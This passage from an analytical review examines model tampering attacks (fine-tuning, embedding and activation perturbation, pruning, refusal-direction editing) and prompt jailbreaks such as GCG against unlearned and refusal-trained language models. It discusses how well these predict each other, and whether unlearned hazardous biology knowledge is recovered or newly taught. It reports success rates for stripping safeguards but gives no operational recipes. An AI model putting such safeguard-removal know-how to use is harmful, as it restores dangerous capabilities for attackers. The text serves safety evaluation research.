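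Judging each release by what it adds can also hide a cumulative increase in dangerous knowledge. If ten open-weight models come out in succession, each scoring three points higher than the last on some test of that knowledge, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, even though the best available score has risen by 30 points. Wallace's and Tse's groups both warn about this problem. Comparison with rival models therefore can't replace a fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" level.

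The comparisons are also out of date. o3 and DeepSeek R1 were reasonable reference points in August 2025, but by late 2026 anyone could download much stronger models. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss adds little is therefore more likely to hold now than when OpenAI reached it, but it doesn't apply to the newer models. The estimate of how capable an attacker could make gpt-oss has become less certain, because attackers can still get the weights and apply training methods that didn't exist in 2025. A developer that publishes weights needs its worst-case estimate to hold for as long as people keep copies.

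### Tests of later open-weight models

Published studies like OpenAI's are hard to find for the major open-weight models released since. Their developers may have run such tests privately, but if so, outsiders can't check how strong the attacks were or what the company would have done about a bad result.

Moonshot took the risk of hacking seriously. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new training would have added 57.5 points with that material included, and removing it prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Most of the skill evidently came from training on other things.

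The 9.5-point difference also gives a rough idea of what an attacker might regain. Someone with similar material and enough hardware could fine-tune the downloaded model on it, and the higher score shows that this model can learn from such material. That is a reason to be less confident than with gpt-oss, where extra hacking exercises barely helped. A malicious fine-tuning test before release could have measured the effect directly.

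Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals offer little protection even against attackers who don't retrain the model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% after the testers bypassed its safeguards using text alone.

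A fine-tuning test that found this model's refusals easy to remove would not have overstated the risk, since its actual safety was just as poor. The test would also have added little, because retraining can hardly make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests than it already is. It would still be useful to test how much more capable an attacker could make the model. Moonshot can fix the weakness in later versions and on its own service, but not in copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI also raised this problem in its *Security Stress Test* of another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

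Z.AI was more cautious in staging access to GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then the company opened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If a tampering test goes badly while a model is available only through the developer's service, the developer can still keep the weights private, which is no longer possible after publication.

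Tse and colleagues call testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open-weight release. They would allow unrestricted publication only if the risk would remain acceptable for versions that attackers have stripped of safeguards or retrained to do harm. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because its developer can't rely on filters or bans. Z.AI helped write the framework, so these demands come partly from within the industry, though endorsing a test is much easier than withholding a finished model that fails it.

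### Fine-tuning services and stolen weights

Closed models can sometimes be tampered with too. Tse and colleagues note that customers of a fine-tuning service can override the safeguards of a model they can't download.

If the provider offers no fine-tuning service, an attacker has to steal the model's weights to tamper with it. In its February report, Anthropic explained that it considers this less likely than an attack by someone with a good jailbreak. Like someone who had downloaded an open-weight model, a successful thief would have no classifiers to get past and no account to lose. Whether anyone will manage the theft depends on the developer's security, which tests of the model cannot measure.

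A thief able to steal weights from a leading AI company probably belongs to the best-equipped of Tse's four groups and could afford extensive retraining. Safeguards that survive 600 steps of fine-tuning instead of six would hardly slow such a thief down, but they would matter more if the weights then leaked to people with fewer resources. Weights have leaked before, though not through this kind of theft. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum.

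A tampering test on a closed model is mainly useful for deciding how well to guard the weights. If a few steps of fine-tuning would turn the model into a capable assistant for making pathogens, theft would be a disaster, and spending heavily on security is reasonable. There is less reason to guard the weights, at least against this kind of misuse, if extensive malicious fine-tuning leaves the model no more useful than those anyone can download.

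### Where the charge of pessimism fails

The charge that these attacks are unrealistic is wrong for open-weight models, and for closed models whose developers plan to publish the weights. People retrain and edit open-weight models, and others download the results. Many users reach these models through a company's filtered service, but an attacker can avoid the filters by downloading the weights. If anything, a developer who tests only a few attacks that take little compute is likely to be too optimistic about the model's safety.

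Critics can still argue about how much money to assume an attacker has. A million-dollar budget is too high for judging what a lone amateur could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not for a criminal group or a government. Critics can also argue that a model that fails the test adds little to what is already available. That would be a reason to release the model anyway, but not to doubt the result.

When a closed model has a fine-tuning service, customers can carry out only the fine-tuning attacks that the service permits. A test is realistic if it stays within the service's limits on data and training steps, but may not be if it goes far beyond them. Customers cannot carry out embedding attacks or change activations, because the provider runs the model.

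Whether such attacks are realistic remains an open question for closed models that outsiders can reach only by sending text. For these models, tampering results are evidence about the risk from ordinary users only if models that are vulnerable to tampering also tend to be vulnerable to prompts.

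## Whether these attacks predict what ordinary prompts can do

If people can only prompt a model, a tampering test is useful only if models that break under tampering also tend to break under prompts. Two experiments have tried both kinds of attack on the same models. Che and colleagues used models trained to unlearn biology knowledge, and *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) used models trained to refuse.

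On the unlearned models, fine-tuning almost always recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack, but it was a poor predictor of how much prompts could recover. Milder forms of tampering better predicted which models were vulnerable to prompts. On the refusing models, simply asking the harmful questions was the best way to rank them.

### Limits and predictions

Let $p_i$ be the success of the best prompt attack on model $i$, and $t_i$ the success of a tampering attack on the same model. Tampering sets a cautious limit if $t_i \ge p_i$ for every model. It gives a prediction if one can work out $p_i$ from $t_i$ with little error. An attack can do either without the other, as in this invented example, where the numbers are percentage points gained on a test:

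| Model | Best prompt attack | Tampering attack A | Tampering attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 45 | 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 35 | 6 |

Attack A's result is always higher than the prompt attack's, but the correlation between the two is exactly zero. A tester who has only A's results knows that prompts gain at most 35 points on model 4, but can't tell that this model is the most vulnerable of the four to prompts. Attack B's result is always lower than the prompt attack's, so using it as an upper limit would be dangerous. But the two have a correlation of 0.99, and doubling B's result predicts the prompt attack's to within a point.

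A developer wants a limit on what ordinary prompts can do when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and a prediction when comparing two models or deciding which one needs more work. Both experiments directly measured how the attacks relate to ordinary prompts, so neither depends on the mathematical ceiling for embedding inputs.

### Sixty-five unlearned models

Che's group applied eight unlearning methods to the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Each method trained on 1,600 passages about hazardous biology and up to 1,600 harmless Wikipedia passages. The researchers saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added one model published by the Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) team, for a total of 65 models. They then measured how much each of 11 attacks raised a model's score on WMDP-Bio.

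Two of the five prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients. BEAST instead searches for suffixes to which the model assigns high probability. In PAIR, a second language model generates a suffix and revises it based on how well it worked. The fifth attack is a handwritten introduction that presents the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts.

The six tampering attacks were:

- a perturbation of the embeddings, within a size limit
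- a perturbation of the activations at layer 5, also within a limit
- pruning 15% of the weights, choosing the least important ones
- LoRA fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
- LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers
- full fine-tuning on biology papers

Every attack was universal, so none could succeed by forcing the right answer to each question separately. Because the developers of the unlearning methods had not trained against these prompts, Che's group used them as stand-ins for unforeseen attacks.

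The table gives the WMDP-Bio score, in per cent, of each method's best checkpoint. The original model scored 70%, and guessing scores 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24 | 38 | 71 |
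| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Prompts gained 1 to 14 points, and tampering gained 8 to 47. In every row, the gain from tampering was an upper bound on the gain from prompts, but usually a very loose one. Tampering could also rank models differently from prompts. For example, RMU did better than representation rerouting under tampering (57% against 66%) but worse under prompts (34% against 28%).

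Fine-tuning also took far less computation than the automated prompt searches. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps were enough to recover more than 30 points for every method that had left the model useful, though their appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step on 64 harmless biology texts recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. GCG, one of the prompt searches, needed at least 5,120 runs of the model. These figures are strong evidence about open-weight models, provided the training restored old knowledge rather than teaching it afresh. For hosted models, the comparison with prompts matters more.

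### How well the limit holds

None of the five prompt attacks did better than the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute's private prompt attack did no better than that fine-tuning attack on 60 of the 65.

Those 65 models are much weaker evidence than 65 separately trained models would be, because checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other. They come from only nine runs, counting the published TAR model. Even if the limit had held in all nine, and the runs were a random sample of unlearned models, the data would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

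The limit also seems to depend on the model having lost something that tampering can restore. On the original Llama 3, which had unlearned nothing, the best prompt attack raised the score from 70% to 75%, and the best tampering attack only to 71%. Che's group found a similar pattern when it repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, using harmful requests instead of biology questions. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on every version except one that someone had trained to comply with everything. These exceptions hardly matter in practice, because a model that already misbehaves when asked doesn't need a cautious limit.

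A more worrying exception is Cascade, a commercial multi-message attack from Haize Labs. On the nine refusal models, tampering's success rate correlated with Cascade's but was generally no higher. So the limit held for single-message attacks but not for Cascade, the strongest prompt attack in the experiment. Users of hosted models can hold long conversations, so multi-message attacks are the ones a limit most needs to cover.

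Prompt attacks have also improved since. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B against an enhanced version of GCG and two attacks that use conversations. For a model trained with a method called OrthoGrad, the best attack raised the biology score from 27% to 62%, close to its 69% before unlearning. Prompts alone therefore raised the score by 35 points, compared with at most 14 in the table above.

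Part of the difference comes from the unlearning methods. OrthoGrad was not among the eight that Che's group tested, and on the two methods that both groups used, the newer attacks gained 16 points on ELM, compared with 14 before, and 3 points on RMU, compared with 8. Still, the result supports the advocates of tampering tests in one respect. A tester who saw prompts recover almost nothing from an unlearned model in 2024 might have concluded that the knowledge was out of reach, while a fine-tuning test would have given reason for caution. The "64 of 65" figure also covers only the prompt attacks of that time. Diamant and colleagues ran no tampering attacks, so nobody knows whether fine-tuning would have stayed ahead of the new ones.

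Training a model specifically to resist fine-tuning attacks can also weaken the limit. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two such defences, TAR and SEAM. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM complied with 1% of the HarmBench requests when asked directly. After the researchers edited out refusal directions, it complied with 93%, counting a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. They did not try prompt searches, but a good result against the attack a developer has trained for does not limit how well other attacks can work.

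Tampering tests also do not cover prompts that contain the unwanted information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology texts and were competitive with the best defences against latent attacks, but could still use unwanted information given in the prompt. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the test, since the user must already have the information. Testing for missing knowledge does not show how well a model would help someone work through a stack of technical papers.

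A limit can rule out serious harm from prompts only if it is low. The only low limit in the table is TAR's 36%, and that model had lost much of its ability to write fluent text, scoring 0.12 on a test of conversation compared with 0.78 for the original. So the experiment includes almost no useful models that passed the tampering test and then faced a determined search for prompts that could cause harm. Its support for treating a pass as reassuring is mostly extrapolated from models that failed.

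### Which attacks track prompts

The attacks that did worst at setting a limit were the better predictors:

| Tampering attack | Best of the five public prompt attacks | The Institute's private prompt attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biology papers, better of two | matched or exceeded it on 64 of 65 models | matched or exceeded it on 60 of 65 models |
| Perturbing embeddings or activations | correlated with it | correlated less |
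| Pruning, or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | correlated with it | still correlated with it |

It is surprising that pruning is one of the best predictors, because nobody prunes a model to learn about biology. One possible explanation is that pruning and training on Wikipedia disturb the model without pushing it towards the forbidden answers. If a slight disturbance is enough to bring the knowledge back, an odd prompt may be enough too. Che and colleagues did find that these two attacks behaved much like the prompt attacks that use no gradients. Fine-tuning on biology papers is powerful enough to break robust and fragile models alike, so it is useful as a worst-case limit but not for comparing how robust models are.

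The Institute's attack is the fairest test because most of the team had no access to it. Embedding and latent attacks have the strongest theoretical case for resembling prompts, but they lost much of their predictive value on this test.

Che's group also looked for common patterns using principal component analysis, which approximates many measurements from a few underlying scores. Three scores per model accounted for 89% of the variation in results across all 11 attacks, so the researchers infer that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

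This figure is weaker evidence of a link between tampering and prompts than it sounds. The researchers describe centring and weighting the results, but not rescaling them, so attacks whose results vary most between models would dominate the analysis. Suppose the two biology fine-tuning attacks have a standard deviation of 15 points and the other nine a standard deviation of 3. Their share of the total variance is

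$$\frac{2 \times 15^2}{2 \times 15^2 + 9 \times 3^2} = \frac{450}{531} \approx 85\%.$$

Two components could then account for 85% of the variation even if the other nine attacks had nothing in common. The real numbers differ, but the main component separated the two fine-tuning attacks from the others. The plain correlations are easier to interpret. Prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks generally had weaker and more varied correlations, both with one another and with prompt attacks.

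A tester who has already run some prompt attacks might still learn more from tampering. To test this, Che's group used the results of a few attacks to predict the highest success that any of six prompt attacks, including the Institute's, would have on a model. They fitted a formula on all but one of the unlearning methods and tested it on the one left out. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Squaring these correlations roughly gives the share of variation explained, which rises from 59% to 69%.

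At least part of this improvement may come from how the researchers chose the predictors, because each figure is for the best combination of four attacks they found. With one prompt attack set aside, there are five ways to choose four of the remaining five. Adding six tampering attacks gives 330 ways, including the original five. The second figure therefore could not have been lower than the first, and the best of 330 combinations will often beat the best of five by chance.

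Che and colleagues argue that the experiment understates the value of tampering attacks. The results of the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so a tester who knows one result can predict the other fairly well. A new attack might resemble the known ones less, which would make tampering results more useful. That is plausible, but the Institute's attack was the closest the experiment came to an unfamiliar one, and most tampering attacks correlated less with it than with the public attacks.

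Two other results limit the claim further. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average, rather than best, performance of prompt attacks. It also gave little information about a different biology test from the Institute after the researchers accounted for that test's 0.64 correlation with WMDP-Bio. Only pruning and Wikipedia training still helped predict results on that test.

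### Thirty-three models that refuse

Hosted models rely on refusals much more than on unlearning, and the nine models in Che's second experiment are too few to settle the question for refusals. In that experiment, three components explained 96% of the variation, but there was no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks. Beyer and colleagues provide better evidence from 33 small open-weight models in several families.

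Researchers tested each model on 300 harmful requests, using six attack methods that together produced 727 prompts per request. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of its prompts worked. Across all models, this came to more than seven million attempts. They then compared how well three tests that take little compute predicted a model's success rate in these attacks: sending the harmful request unchanged, prefilling the reply with a few compliant words, and running an embedding attack.

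Which test predicts best depends on the measure. Embedding attacks did better than direct requests on Pearson correlation (how closely the points lie to a straight line), scoring 0.87. Direct requests did best on Spearman correlation (which compares only the order of the models), scoring 0.94 across model families. The other two tests had Spearman correlations of 0.90 and 0.79. The 0.90 presumably belongs to the embedding attack, because Beyer's group rates prefilling as generally the weakest.

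Models' compliance rates on direct requests can rank them well by attack success rate and still have a weak linear relationship with it, because most models refuse nearly all direct requests. Suppose four models comply with 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 20% of direct requests, and the full set of attacks succeeds on 30%, 60%, 95% and 100%. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.67. Among the versions of Llama 3 8B that Beyer's group tested, the Pearson correlation for direct requests was 0.62.

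Testing with direct requests also requires a large sample. With fewer than 50 requests, embedding attacks ranked the models better than direct requests did. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, a test of 20 will show no failures 82% of the time, and the model will look the same as one that never complies. With 300 requests, that happens only 5% of the time.

All three tests take much less computing time than the full set of attacks, which took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one Nvidia H100 processor, or about six days for 300 requests. An embedding attack took about five seconds per request, or 25 minutes for 300. A direct or prefilled request took about one second, or five minutes for 300.

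These results weaken the case for tampering tests. A tester who wants to know which of several models is most likely to withstand jailbreaks could do at least as well by asking each model a few hundred harmful questions, which doesn't require access to the weights. Embedding attacks work better when the tester wants to estimate the actual success rate or can't run many requests.

Embedding attacks may also have an advantage with very robust models. Models that comply with only one direct request in 10,000 will usually score zero on a test of 300 requests. An embedding attack might still reveal differences between them. Beyer and colleagues expect direct testing to need more and more requests as models improve, though their experiment did not include models as robust as the best commercial ones.

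A low rate of compliance with direct requests can also be misleading. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct requests until the testers bypassed its safeguards with text prompts. One model can't refute a correlation across 33 models, but it shows that a model can comply with other prompts far more often than with direct requests.

### Predicting from other models' replies

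Testers without access to a model's weights can also estimate how vulnerable it is by comparing it with similar models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent the same prompts to 79 models, including hosted ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They turned each reply into a vector and placed models that reply alike close together. For a new model, their method combines the known results of its neighbours with the model's own results on a small sample of prompts.

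With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, the method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, where guessing scores about 0.25 and perfect selection scores 1. Replies to harmless prompts were about as useful for placing the models as replies to harmful ones.

This method is an alternative to tampering for predicting how well prompt attacks will work, but not for setting an upper limit on what they can do. Helm and colleagues predicted average success on a fixed list of attack prompts, whereas a determined attacker keeps searching until something works. The 0.94 also comes from counting replies without refusal phrases. That measure is unreliable, though using a language model as judge gave similar rankings of the models. Nobody has yet compared this method with tampering on the same models, so it is unclear whether white-box access would add anything to it.

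### From small models to frontier models

In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argues that resistance to tampering should be a research priority for closed models as well as open ones, as a step towards wider robustness. For closed models, that argument depends on results from small open-weight models carrying over to much larger ones. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment on frontier models, but several studies from this year are relevant to whether the results would carry over.

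All 65 of Che's unlearned models come from a single pretraining run, the long first stage of training on general text. This matters because models from the same run are more alike in which jailbreaks break them than models from separate runs, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave 75 small base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The correlation between the prompts that broke two models was 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run and 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

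Models from the same pretraining run have more similar weaknesses than models from different runs. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on another in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. A pattern that holds among Llama 3's descendants may therefore partly reflect their shared pretraining.

These numbers are weaker evidence against Che's conclusions than they seem. Chang and colleagues ran no tampering attacks and mainly compared which prompts worked, while Che's group measured how much an attack achieved overall. The most effective prompts against one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. An attack's overall strength may therefore carry over between models much better than the details of which prompts work.

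Tampering does work on other model families. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to eight billion weights, and extended the tests to models with 32 and 70 billion. For each of the 21, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1 while reducing the model's general ability by no more than 10%.

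Such uniform failure barely helps predict which models will give way to prompts, and it rules out almost nothing as an upper limit on what prompts can do. Hossain and colleagues also found that chat and safety training had opposite effects on tamper resistance in Llama 3 and Qwen3, which is a good reason not to generalise from one model family. They did not compare tampering attacks with prompt attacks.

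The range of prompt attacks has also grown. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), Fang, Zheng and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks from the papers describing them, which took 28 minutes each on average. They ran the jailbreaks on ten models, including GPT-5.1, and found that which attacks worked depended strongly on the model. In Che's experiment, by contrast, the success rates of the prompt attacks rose and fell together across models, so the best of five was a reasonable summary of a model's weakness. If success rates are less correlated on newer models, a single number for "vulnerability to prompts" is less informative and harder to predict with any test.

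If users can only prompt a frontier model, the evidence supports treating poor results under a fine-tuning attack as a reason to search harder for jailbreaks, but not as an estimate of how many exist. Good results are mildly reassuring about single-message attacks and less reassuring about long conversations. To compare models, a tester should start with several hundred direct requests, then add embedding attacks or pruning if too few requests succeed to tell the models apart.

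Only the developers can tamper with their largest models, so only they can find out whether the link holds for those models. A developer could record the results of a fixed set of tampering attacks before each release, then record the most serious jailbreak anyone finds in the following six months. Ten releases would be a small sample, but neither experiment tested frontier models against real attackers.

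## Whether an attack uncovers a capability or teaches it

When fine-tuning raises a model's score on a biology test, it may have restored access to knowledge the model already had, or it may have taught the model new biology. A user might also get the existing knowledge out of the original model with a prompt, but not the new knowledge. Attacks that leave the weights unchanged raise the same doubt, because an attacker with enough control over a model's activations can determine every word of its output.

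### Dictated outputs

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can force a model to output. The experiments used eight small models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights. Fort drew the target tokens at random, so the targets were gibberish that no model could have learned in training. He then used gradients to change the activations of one or more prompt tokens just after the embedding layer, with no limit on the size of the changes. Changing a single token's activations was enough to force about 24 to 128 tokens of gibberish, depending on the model.

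All the information in such an output comes from the attacker. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, one token's activations are 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 33,000 bits. Those activations could force 128 output tokens, which contain only about 2,000 bits, since picking one token out of 50,000 takes about 16 bits.

If a tester fits a separate attack to each question, success may not show that the model knew the answers. Two bits are enough to specify the answer to a four-option question, so an attack that forces the letter C can appear to recover knowledge the model never had. Attacks that target only the opening of a reply are less open to this objection, because the model still has to write the answer itself.

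The attacker's control shrinks when one perturbation has to work on several prompts, each with its own target. Fort found that the longest text an attacker can force is roughly

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{a}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of tokens that one token's activations can force, $a$ is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, and $n$ is the number of prompts. With $\kappa = 128$, one token's activations can force 16 tokens on each of eight prompts, the most that Fort tried. If the rule held for the 130 requests on which Schwinn's group fitted its universal attack, a single free vector could dictate about one token per request.

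Schwinn's group tested a universal attack on unseen requests. This rules out word-for-word forcing, because an attacker can't dictate the answer to a request they have never seen. But such an attack can still teach the model something general that helps with many questions, such as a habit of picking the longest option.

### Deeb and Roger's test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin by defining what it would mean for a model to have lost a fact. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine training one model in our world, where the answer is 1948, and another in a world where every text gives 1949, and then applying the same unlearning method to both. The method has removed the fact if nobody can tell from the weights which model is which. With $Y$ as the answer, $\theta$ as the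 weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ as the weights afterwards, this means

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. If both dates were equally likely at first and an expert could use the weights to guess right 75% of the time, the weights would retain about 0.19 of the original 1 bit. The definition works only for facts that people can't guess from general knowledge.

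Nobody can run this experiment on a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate its result indirectly. They collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, meaning that knowing all but one of them wouldn't help anyone guess the last. They split these facts at random into two sets, T and V, and apply an unlearning method to both. Then they retrain the model on T and test it on V. If the facts are independent, the model can't have learned anything about V from T, so any knowledge of V that comes back must still have been in the weights. Retraining on T can bring it back because the unlearning method probably hid both sets in much the same way.

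They applied this test to Llama 3 8B, using 628 facts for T and 157 for V. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They tried three unlearning methods, which were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and set each so that accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5%. They summarised the results as

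$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after training on T}}.$$

The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with every method. The original model is also trained on T, a sensible precaution because practice with the quiz format may raise any model's score.

The rate slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%, and after correcting for guessing, the model has regained about 83% of what it knew. A model that had lost everything would have a recovery rate of 31% from guessing alone. Even after this correction, the unlearning methods had clearly hidden much more knowledge than they removed.

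Deeb and Roger also checked the test itself, using names and birth years they paired at random so that the facts were certainly independent. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. To build a model that certainly still had the facts, they taught it the birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them, which lowered its accuracy to 35%. Retraining on T raised it to 83%. These are the two reference models that Kaur recommends, one with the knowledge and one without, and the test separated them well.

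On the birthdays, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above chance. The third, RMU, still had a high rate. Facts that a model learns in fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and an unlearning method that works on invented facts may fail on real ones.

The weak point is that Deeb and Roger ran the control with the ignorant model only on the birthdays, while the 88% comes from the real facts. An equivalent control for historical dates would need a model as capable as Llama 3 that knows no twentieth-century history. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and then retraining on T might not bring back V. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't easily be divided into independent facts.

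### Facts that only look independent

The birthdays passed the check for independence, but TOFU, a widely used set of questions and answers about 200 made-up authors, did not. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it couldn't have known anything about these authors beforehand. If an attacker had trained a successfully unlearned model on the same questions, the improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues call this information injection.

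They attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in the data, but a simpler explanation for part of it may be that the same authors appear in both sets of questions. They say each question is about a different person, but the dataset has ten questions per author. Unless they split it by author, a random 500 questions would include at least one about each of roughly 94% of the authors, and an author's birthplace may be a clue to where their novels are set. Either way, a tester can't assume that two sets of facts are independent just because no question appears in both.

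This may weaken earlier recovery results. One of the most striking comes from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, in which Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked a published version of Zephyr-7B whose developers had used RMU to lower its WMDP-Bio score from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning it on five examples raised the score to 62.4%. Feng's group describes the five examples as coming from the harmless retain set, but Łucki and colleagues say they were abstracts from the forget set. Fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set raised the score to 61.6%.

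Injection can explain very little of the rise to 62.4%. The rise means that the model could answer about 550 more of the test's 1,273 questions without guessing, so each abstract would have had to supply 110 answers in at most 1,024 tokens. This model's training texts were also not in multiple-choice form, so it couldn't have learned test-taking tricks from them.

The evidence is weaker for two other versions of Zephyr in the same experiment. Fine-tuning raised the score of one from 29.5% to 47.4%, and the score of the other, which had only learned to refuse, from 27.9% to 57.3%. Łucki's group trained these two on multiple-choice questions, so some of the improvement may be the kind Feng's group found.

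### The capacity of a 100-token prompt

Feng and colleagues extend the objection to prompts. Łucki's group had also attacked the RMU model with an improved version of GCG, which searched for a string of about 100 tokens to put in front of every question. This prefix raised the score from 29.9% to 53.9%. The attack didn't change the weights, so it seems natural to conclude that the knowledge was still in them.

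But the prefix might have contained the answers. Zephyr has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prefix can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Each four-option answer takes two bits, and they round the test to 1,300 questions and the score to 55%. The correct answers then amount to

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits},$$

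which would just fit.

This calculation overstates how much information the prefix would need to store, because a model gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing. A prefix that stored 38.5% of the answers, using about 980 bits, would score 53.9% if the model guessed the rest. In theory, a code that tolerated errors could reach that score with about 350 bits. Correcting the calculation therefore makes the objection look stronger.

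The 1,500-bit figure for the prompt is too generous to the objection, because it assumes the model can decode every bit, and models don't use prompts that efficiently. In the smallest Pythia model Fort tested, an attacker needed about eight prompt tokens to force one token of output. At that rate, a 100-token prefix could force about 12 tokens, or 190 bits, which is less than even the theoretical minimum. That model had only 70 million weights and the search was simple, so the figure for Zephyr could be considerably higher.

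The more serious problem is that the prefix, however much room it has, can contain only answers that the search had some way of obtaining. Łucki's group optimised the prefix on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Memorising all six would raise the score on 1,273 questions by about half a percentage point, but the score rose by 24 points, or about 300 questions.

The search also drew on the original Zephyr, which could answer many of the questions. It rewarded prefixes that brought the unlearned model's activations closer to the original's, but compared them only on the six questions and short continuations of them. The activations could have conveyed something general about how the original model processes biology questions, but it is hard to see how they could have conveyed the answers to 300 questions that the search never used.

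Researchers can also leak information about the test answers into an attack by choosing among results. If they try 1,000 prefixes and report the one that scores best on the full test, their choice conveys at most about 10 bits. That is far too little to matter here, but it could matter on a test with 20 questions.

Feng's group tried to show directly that a prompt can inject knowledge. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on the WMDP-Bio test until it had largely memorised the answers. They then optimised a prefix on this model using seven questions. When they put the prefix before the questions given to the ordinary version, which had not memorised the answers, that version's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

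The overfitted model could have supplied the answers, a possible source that was absent from Łucki's experiment. But small models are often bad at multiple-choice questions even when they know something about the subject, so the prefix may instead have helped this one use what it knew. Repeating the experiment with a model that had memorised wrong answers could show which explanation is right. If the prefix then pushed the ordinary model towards the wrong answers, it would be injecting them, but if the score still rose, it would be drawing out knowledge the model already had.

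Another of Feng's results is harder to dismiss. The attack scored 53.9% when Feng's group counted whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer, but only 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote. Łucki's group had noticed something similar. Their prefixes could get the unlearned model to respond again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Perhaps the noise that RMU adds still disrupted longer answers. Whatever the reason, the attack had restored an ability to pick the right option from a list, which is much less useful to someone making a weapon than an ability to explain what to do.

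### Attacks that use the original model

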